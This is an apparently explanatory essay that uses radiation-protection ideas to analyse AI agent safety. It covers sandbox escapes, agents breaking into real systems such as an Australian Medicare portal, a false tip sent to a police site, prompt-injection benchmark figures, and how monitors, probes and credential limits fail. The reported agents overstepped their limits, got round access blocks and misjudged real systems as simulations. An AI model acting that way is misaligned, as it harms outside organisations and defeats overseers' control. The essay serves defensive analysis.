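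Lead does not have this weakness, because absorbing one gamma ray does not help the next one through. The sandbox gave full protection for an hour and then none. A half-value layer can't describe such a barrier, because the barrier's protection depends on whether the agent has found the gap. Once it has, the barrier provides little protection for the rest of the run unless somebody repairs it.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work, so a model could stop following a restriction it was given at the start. This is another reason to expect more trouble late in a run. The company trained the model to remember better and reports that it then stayed within its instructions for longer. In radiation terms, this training weakens the source instead of shortening the exposure.

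### What a cap would cost

A time limit alone would have prevented the speedrun incident only if it had stopped the model within an hour of its first attempt to get out. A limit that short on every run would keep the model from solving the problems it was built for, which take days. Workers can rehearse a repair near a radiation source to make it quicker, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take to settle an open problem in mathematics.

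One compromise is to stop the agent regularly and start a new run from its notes. But notes full enough to preserve a week of mathematics could also preserve a list of everything the agent has tried against the sandbox, and the new run would then continue the old one. Starting with empty notes would avoid this but lose the work. Somebody would have to judge what to keep, because regular restarts alone would not separate the mathematics from the sandbox attempts.

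A time limit makes more sense for routine work, because the job's usual length is known and the limit would rarely cut off useful work. If an agent normally tidies a folder in ten minutes and is still running after three hours, it has probably met an obstacle, and the OpenAI model became dangerous when it met obstacles.

### Limiting the permission instead of the run

An organisation can also let the agent run for a week but limit how long its permissions last. Software usually gains access to a mailbox or database by presenting a credential, such as a key or token, which is a string of characters that often works for anyone who holds it. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn that people are giving agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get the agents working. The keys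 then turn up unprotected in configuration files and logs. They argue that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials, and they favour "just-in-time access", where the agent receives a permission when it needs one and does not keep it.

The draft of NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a separate guide for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, recommends that access tokens be valid for no more than one hour, with shorter periods for riskier systems and single-use tokens for some high-risk applications. The final guide became available in September 2026 (NIST, 2026). For longer work, a program can hold a second token that it exchanges for fresh access tokens, and the issuer can refuse the exchange if something looks wrong.

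Short-lived credentials apply the radiation worker's time rule fairly directly to theft. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment stays valid for another half hour on average, while a one-year key stays valid for another six months, almost 9,000 times as long. Shorter lifetimes don't necessarily reduce the damage by the same factor, since a thief with good software may take everything of value in the first five minutes.

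Expiry does much less when the source is the agent itself, because an agent that holds a token legitimately can renew it every hour for a week. Expiry then limits nothing unless each renewal checks that the task still needs the access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes an organisation that lets an agent handle customer support tickets and grants it broad access at start-up, without such checks. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals, and the attacker reaches account controls and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission at every use would have blocked the attacker's route to those systems.

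Granting access task by task also assumes that somebody knows what the task requires. Security specialists use "least privilege" to mean giving no more access than the job needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be temporary and tied to a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but the project to demonstrate solutions was still being planned in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

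A research agent working on an open problem is about the hardest case for least privilege. Tight permissions would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandbox already ruled out the access that the model obtained. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find credentials that somebody left behind. Short credential lifetimes help with leftover credentials, because an expired credential is useless to whoever finds it. They work partly as distance, because they reduce what the agent can reach.

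### Reviewing the whole run

The usual safeguard for AI assistants checks one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. On a long run, users soon tire of the constant requests and learn to click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person approves one.

Careful approval can also fail when steps are reviewed one at a time. In the case of the private solutions, OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable by itself while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Banks face the same problem when customers split a large cash deposit into several smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold, because a clerk who sees only one deposit has no reason to object.

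OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the run in progress and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects what has happened and decides whether to continue. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an earlier system that reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so a problem in a run of several days could be discovered days too late.

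Reviewers need to examine an agent's whole run because the risk of an action can depend on the actions before it. A safety officer can add up a worker's radiation doses from Monday and Tuesday in any order. With an agent, reading a file may be harmless on Monday but complete a breach on Tuesday. The reviewer has to judge what the sequence is leading to, and can mistake a harmless sequence for a harmful one or the reverse.

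False alarms are a bigger problem on long runs. If a monitor checked a run once an hour and wrongly paused it at 1 per cent of checks, fewer than one in five week-long runs would finish without an interruption. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to interrupt less without weakening it. Users may also tire of alarms and resume paused runs without careful review, particularly if most alarms are false and they want the result.

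### What the replays showed

Besides adding the monitor and the training on instructions, OpenAI gave users a better view of what a session had done and turned the incidents into new tests. It then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

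The misses included a case in which a model explored other running machines under its user's name without good reason, and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In another, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so the outcome was mild partly because of luck.

OpenAI published no counts, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from a third to a half or from a half to nearly all. The model also did not always attempt the same thing in the replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect. Above all, the replays tested the safeguards on kinds of failure that OpenAI had already seen. Mowshowitz objected to this approach in general, arguing that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

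OpenAI responds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every failure, so some will appear only in use, and a limited deployment is the place to find them. It reports that improving the model on the incident-based tests also improved its behavior in real work, which suggests that the patches helped somewhat beyond the original cases. When OpenAI published the report, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and the company had observed no serious circumvention.

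In August OpenAI went back to strengthening its barriers. After an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, the company tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened the safeguards.

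## Repeated prompt-injection attempts against AI agents

OpenAI's long-running agent got past its restrictions without anyone attacking it. Agents that read email, web pages or shared documents also have to withstand attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. An agent summarizing an inbox might then forward private messages to a stranger. The attacker is the source, acting through the agent, and the user is the exposed party, because the agent can reach the user's files, messages and money.

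Most prompt-injection attempts fail, but an attacker can try again. Security testers publish the chance that an attack succeeds within one, ten or a hundred attempts. The number of attempts is the closest measured equivalent to exposure time for AI agents. If risk rose with attempts the way radiation dose rises with minutes near a radioactive source, halving the attempts would halve the risk.

### How Gray Swan counts a success

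Most public figures on repeated attempts come from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people attack AI models to find their weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest behind the company's current benchmark. Gray Swan designed the contest's 41 scenarios with the UK government's AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

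In each scenario, an agent had a legitimate task, and the attacker could write one piece of the content that the agent would read. The agent used tools such as an online shop's or a bank's in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. The attacker had to make the agent take one particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss the deadline. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final answer from hinting at what had happened. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the answer.

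About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injected message, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks work.

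Gray Swan builds the benchmark from attacks that worked against several models and replays them against newer ones. The result at k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attacks succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing document the company published with the model in July, used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

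Both replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had come to score too close to perfect to be told apart. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that attackers on that benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with 10 and 63.0 per cent with 100.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

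If every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the same constant-rate model used for an agent's run, with attempts in place of hours. For Opus 4.5, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.047. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.953¹⁰, or 0.62, which leaves a 38 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. With 100 attempts, that chance would be 99 per cent.

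| Model and benchmark | One attempt | More attempts, measured | More attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | 6% |
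| Claude Fable 5.1, 37 scenarios | 0.07% | 1.0% within 15 | 1% |

Attackers succeeded less often than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest where they succeeded most. For Opus 4.5, reducing the attempts from 100 to 10 would cut exposure by nine tenths but risk by less than half. For Fable 5.1, risk rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, as the radiation rule predicts, reaching 0.7 per cent within 10 attempts and 1.0 per cent within 15. Anthropic rounds the single-attempt rate to 0.1 per cent, but it is closer to 0.07 per cent. That rate is based on only five successes in 7,124 tests, so the agreement with the rule could partly be luck.

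On the July benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded more often than fifteen attempts against Opus 5. A GPT-5.6 Sol user would therefore have reduced the risk of a successful attack more by switching to Opus 5 than by limiting each attacker from fifteen attempts to one. In the radiation analogy, switching models corresponds to using a weaker source, and limiting attempts corresponds to cutting exposure time. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their dedicated prompt-injection safeguards, but tested other companies' models as publicly released, including any such safeguards they had.

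The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September, when Gray Swan used new attacks and scenarios. The September test also ran with Anthropic's ordinary blocking filters, which pass some requests to an older model. The strength of an attempt therefore depends on who wrote the attack, so attempts are not a fixed unit like minutes. The figures for Opus 4.5 also suggest this, at 0.5 per cent for contestants' attempts of all kinds and 4.7 per cent for the older benchmark's attacks.

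Newer models have published single-attempt rates, but fewer have curves showing how an attacker's success rises with repeated attempts. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of injections hidden in outside content. If every attempt had the same independent 2.87 per cent chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed 35 per cent of the time. If nearly all the failures came from a few kinds of task, the figure would be far lower, and most users would be at little risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test.

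### Easy and hard scenarios

The measured curves fall below the formula because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, the same effect that Zhao described for agents' tasks. For example, if each attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of scenarios and none in the rest, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5, or 4.7 per cent, which matches the measured rate. Within ten attempts, an attacker would succeed in 54 per cent of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34 per cent of all scenarios. By a hundred attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, and the curve would have levelled off at 63 per cent.

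These two invented groups reproduce all three measured figures to within half a percentage point. So do others. The hard scenarios need not be immune, and could have a very small chance per attempt:

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios alike, 4.7% per attempt | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest immune | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
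| 60% of scenarios at 7.8%, the rest at 0.08% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 82% |

The last two rows are the same up to 100 attempts but differ by 19 points at 1,000. A test of 100 attempts therefore can't show whether the remaining scenarios are safe or just take more attempts to break. The same uncertainty applies to small radiation doses.

Anthropic's browser tests show the same clustering directly. Testers put Fable 5.1 in 110 web environments and attacked it ten times in each, with its injection safeguards off. All 29 successes came from the 100 attempts in just 10 environments, and none of the 1,000 attempts in the other 100 environments worked. If the successes had been spread at random, about 26 environments would have had at least one. The average success rate of 2.64 per cent describes neither group, and it greatly understates the risk for a user whose work resembles one of the ten.

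A mixture like this can only lower the curve relative to the formula, because attackers waste some attempts on scenarios where they have already succeeded and others on scenarios where they never will.

### Attackers who learn between attempts

Gray Swan's benchmark uses recorded attacks, so a failed attack does not improve the next one. A real attacker can learn from failure, as OpenAI's agent may have done in its sandbox, and this learning raises the chance of success over repeated attempts. If the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without learning.

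The contest showed little sign that attackers improved with practice. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout. But these totals combine the results of hundreds of people, who could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked. Individuals may have improved and then moved on to harder targets, or beginners may have diluted the results of experts. A small number of skilled contestants also had a disproportionate influence on the totals.

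Better evidence comes from Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack AI agents. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 software tasks, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same tasks, with 200 attempts per task. In the September figures, 2.68 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded on 27 of the 40 tasks. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded on 90.93 per cent of attempts, and at least once on all 40 tasks.

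Both tests used the same model, Opus 5, but the attacker's practice multiplied the success rate by 34. The count of 200 attempts does not include that practice. Unlike a caesium source, attackers improve with practice, so a number of attempts that is safe in September may be unsafe by December.

Anthropic considers this a very permissive test. Shade practised on the exact tasks it was later tested on, whereas real attackers generally don't know how their target has set up its agent. The 90.93 per cent rate is a poor estimate of danger in ordinary use, but it shows that a low rate against an earlier attacker is little guarantee of a low rate against a later one.

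OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes another attacker model, which learned through self-play, a method in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. The model finds weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them before release. One reason OpenAI gave for training it was that its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests.

### Coding, graphical interfaces and safeguards

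What the agent is doing also affects how fast the risk grows with repeated attempts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026, no attack succeeded in a coding setting, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical setting, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent.

Successful attacks in the graphical tests also cluster by scenario. If each attempt independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, yet every attempt failed in about a fifth of the scenarios. Anthropic's later graphical tests use 14 scenarios, and 78.6 and 57.1 per cent correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14. If Opus 4.6 was tested on the same number, the safeguards prevented attacks from succeeding in three scenarios.

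Test results differ on whether coding agents resist prompt injection better than agents that use a graphical interface. In Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts at Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time in graphical scenarios, 0.3 per cent in coding and not at all in tool use. Against Opus 5, however, even the weaker version of Shade broke 27 of 40 coding tasks but only 1 of 14 graphical ones. The 0 per cent for Opus 4.6 described only one attacker at one time. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about defences in general, citing earlier research in which adaptive attackers got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

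Anthropic's main additional barrier is a set of "probes", which inspect whatever the agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. If probes worked like lead, they would remove the same fraction of successful attacks everywhere. They don't:

| Model and test (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
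| Opus 5, coding, earlier Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% | 6.9-fold |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 5.0-fold |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 4.4-fold |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger Shade | 19.47% | 15.76% | 1.2-fold |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.18% | 0.18% | none |

Without probes, Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, resisted the stronger Shade best, but adding probes helped it little. Perhaps the few attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 were also subtle enough to get past the probes, in which case the two protections overlap and their effects don't multiply. The last row is based on just five successful attempts, all in one scenario, so it may only mean that the probes miss one kind of attack.

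Even a good barrier may not stop an attacker who can try many times. In the second row, the probes stopped four out of five attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the stronger Shade still broke all 40 tasks. At a success rate of 90.93 per cent, an attacker needs on average 1.1 attempts to get through. The probes lower the rate to 18.21 per cent, which raises the average to about 5.5 attempts, still far fewer than the 200 available.

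Anthropic's strongest arrangement, auto mode, adds a classifier (a separate AI system) that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. An attack has to get past the probes on the way in and the classifier on the way out. With auto mode on, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in the browser tests succeeded. That is a strong result, but because successes cluster, the 110 environments are a better guide than the 1,100 attempts. By the usual statistical rule, even with no weak environment found among 110, up to about 2.7 per cent of similar environments could be weak. The attacks also date from tests on the older Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

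One of Anthropic's safeguards made injection easier. Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers meant to stop its misuse for hacking. When they block a request, it goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to injection. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 received about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack came through it, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifiers may have diverted the more dangerous attacks, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood them. Still, the effect resembles the X-rays produced by a badly chosen lead shield. The effect did not appear on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded equally rarely against both models.

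### What a limit on attempts would achieve

Websites routinely limit password guessing by locking an account after several wrong attempts. This works because the website receives every guess along with the account it was for. Failed prompt injections are harder to count, because each may look like any other email or web page, and the attacker can send the next one from a new address. If the agent ignores the hidden instruction without reporting it, no failed attempt is recorded. An organisation could limit how many outside documents an agent reads in a run, but this would also limit useful work.

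Detection is a more practical way to shorten an attack. Anthropic argues that real attackers get fewer attempts than testers do, because each one increases the chance that somebody notices. Suppose that defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + d − pd)

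If each attempt against Sol has a 3.1 per cent chance of success (p), an attacker who is never noticed is certain to succeed eventually. The chance of eventual success falls to 24 per cent if defenders notice one failed attempt in ten, and to 6 per cent if they notice half. The formula assumes that p is constant and that the attacker can't come back under another name. Under those assumptions, the probes are useful even against attacks the agent would have ignored anyway, because they can alert defenders to them.

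Limits and alarms do not cover attacks that an attacker practices elsewhere. An attacker can open an account, set up a similar agent and try attacks on it until one works, then send the victim only that one. Shade's training on earlier Claude models is practice of this kind, and it carried over to later models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several companies' models. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models, so practice on one model does not always carry over to others. Developers can look for suspicious practice on their own services, but not on models that people download and run themselves.

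An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can also spread the attempts. Take someone with 1,000 attempts to make against users of Opus 4.5, and suppose each user's situation is like a scenario drawn at random from the older benchmark:

| How the attacker spends 1,000 attempts | Chance per user | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts on each of 10 users | 63.0% | 6 |
| 10 attempts on each of 100 users | 33.6% | 34 |
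| 1 attempt on each of 1,000 users | 4.7% | 47 |

A strict limit of one attempt per user would protect each user well, but it would not stop the attacker's best strategy, which is to spread attempts across many users. Spreading an attack this way produces more victims because the attacker stops wasting attempts on users who are hard to reach or already compromised, whereas splitting a radiation job among more workers leaves the expected harm unchanged.

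The figure of 47 is only an average. Radiation-induced cancers occur largely independently in different people, but a thousand users of the same agent are all exposed to the same weaknesses. If they all give it similar work, one hidden instruction in a popular web page may affect hundreds of them or none. To reduce the total, a company has to limit how many agents the same text can reach, for instance by removing a flagged email from every inbox it protects.

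A per-user limit helps most when attackers are targeting a specific organisation and can't copy its agent, for example because the agent is built on private tools and documents. Practising elsewhere then helps the attackers less, and their failed attempts happen where the organisation can see them. For an assistant that anyone can sign up for, it is safer to assume that an attacker has made hundreds of private attempts before the first visible one, and to design the agent so that text from outside can't expose private data or trigger harmful actions.

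## Agents that acted on outside systems: the Medicare portal and Anthropic's evaluations

The closest AI counterpart to stepping back from a radioactive source is separation, which means making it impossible for a model to reach a system. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered, weeks or months afterward, that models they were training or testing had acted on other people's computers. These agents were working on tasks from their own developers with a live internet connection, and no attacker had misled them.

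### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model that was still in training and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on the country's universal health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports this sequence of events, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

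OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had got the server to run its commands by sending them through the public part of the site, without needing a password. According to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, the agent had bypassed repeated access blocks in the process. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back into the server.

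The direct damage was small, perhaps partly because the task called only for spending figures. Someone with worse aims might have used the same flaw to do more harm.

Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's models also gained unauthorised access to systems of two state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. The company did not think the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare was serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access". A failed attempt can therefore go unreported, even when it leads the agent to move on to a weaker target.

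OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. They found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company began the review after its models escaped from an isolated test environment in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Services Australia. The company later said it had wanted to give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its email at 2.42am to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and he made it public on 23 September.

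OpenAI apologised and set out its changes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and was giving agents stored copies of web pages instead. Smalley and Greig quote the company as saying that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review, though OpenAI made that claim already knowing what to look for. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The Australian government set up its own task force and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

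### Anthropic's report of 9 October

Anthropic's cases were more varied, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its assessment.

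The Philadelphia police came forward about a false tip that an Anthropic model had submitted through their website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the murders listed (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

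The tip was marked as spam, so investigators probably spent little time on it. The police were still angry, pointing out that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it.

A better-protected server would have stopped the agent in the Medicare case but not the model in this case, because anyone may use a tip form. The model used the form normally but had nothing to report. The mistake was to let a model submit forms on pages that nobody had checked. Anderson describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. A browsing tool that cannot submit forms protects such a site better than an instruction to stop.

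### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four earlier ones. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the earlier cases. All three took place in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the practice networks.

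One exercise used a fictional company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

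OpenAI's long-running agent had to find a way out of its sandbox, but these models only had to use a connection that nobody knew was there. Anthropic had also left off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, because it wanted to measure what the models could do and thought they were contained. It says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. In radiation terms, the testers relied on distance and left out the shielding, though the two multiply each other's effect only when both are present.

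Most of the incidents in both companies' reports went unnoticed for weeks or months:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic exercise, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Three other Anthropic exercises | April or later | 24 July | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
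| Philadelphia police site | 18 July | During a review begun in July | 7 October |

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 runs, missed the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The wider search found no further case as serious as the first four.

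Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a capture-the-flag test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately enabled internet access, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and ran the model without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

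### Cutting off the live internet

Anthropic responded in October by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension will last until the company is confident that it can monitor its agents, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

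In radiation terms, this is an increase in distance. The testers have moved the model to where it can't reach the police website, without making it less capable or putting a filter between it and the site. Stepping back only reduces the radiation a technician receives, but if the separation works, the model can't submit any tips at all.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This description doesn't establish that the classifier works, and in July Anthropic mistakenly believed that its exercises were offline. Anthropic also checked recent tests and found several faults in how it had set up its sandboxes. Models had used some of these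 faults, but without compromising any outside system.

The suspension limits what testers can learn. Testers using a stored copy of a website can see whether a model finds the right figure, but not how it deals with a page that changes, a form that returns an error or a login that expires. They can build imitation websites to test some of this, but they are less likely to imitate events that nobody expects, such as a stranger's computer downloading something the model has published.

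Offline tests also reveal less about how a model behaves when the consequences are real. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic wants its models to stop when they recognise a real target, preferably sooner than this one did, but it observed this behaviour only because the test had accidentally reached the internet. An imitation site has no real company behind it for the model to recognise. The model may attack the site because it has worked out that the attack is harmless, or behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested.

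Mythos 5 badly misjudged whether it was acting on real systems. It noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. Offline tests can measure how a model behaves when it recognizes that it is in a simulation, but they can't reproduce this mistake because it requires a real system.

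Сизов also reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for search and computer use. These skills are best tested on live websites, so the suspension limits testing where Anthropic most needs it. Customers want agents that can use the live web. If testers never see how a model behaves there, it will make its first mistakes on real sites while customers are using it, though with the safeguards of a released product. In July, Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against its risks.

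### Why extra steps do not add distance

The inverse-square rule gives a radiation worker a fixed return for each step back. To see whether anything similar holds for an AI agent, take a small network:

agent → tool server → company network → internet → public portal

There are four links between the agent and the portal. The agent is a model that can only produce text, so when it writes a request for a web page, a program on the tool server carries it out. The company network passes the request to the internet, which delivers it to the portal, and the reply comes back the same way.

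If risk fell with the square of the number of links, adding four more would cut it to a quarter. But most links on the internet simply forward whatever arrives. Suppose that link i lets a harmful request through with probability qᵢ, whatever the other links do. The chance that the request reaches the portal is then

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

For a link that forwards everything, q is 1, so any number of such links leaves the result unchanged. One link with a q of zero makes the whole product zero, wherever it is on the path. The risk therefore depends on whether a path exists and what each link permits:

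| Arrangement | Links to the live portal | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Live web access | 4 | Read pages, send forms, look for flaws |
| Live access through four more relays | 8 | The same |
| Tool server loads pages but refuses to submit forms | 4 | Read pages, and exploit any flaw that loading a page can trigger |
| Tool server allows only listed sites, without the portal | None directly | Nothing, unless a listed site passes requests on |
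| Tool server holds only stored copies | None | Nothing; the agent reads old pages |

The third and fourth rows are the hardest to get right, because a link permits whatever its software will do, even if its owner never intended it. Services Australia meant its portal to answer questions about statistics, but the server would also carry out other instructions. Link-shortening services are also meant for a harmless purpose, but Claude used them to get round limits on its fetch tool. A list of allowed sites can therefore leave open a path that nobody on the security team has thought of.

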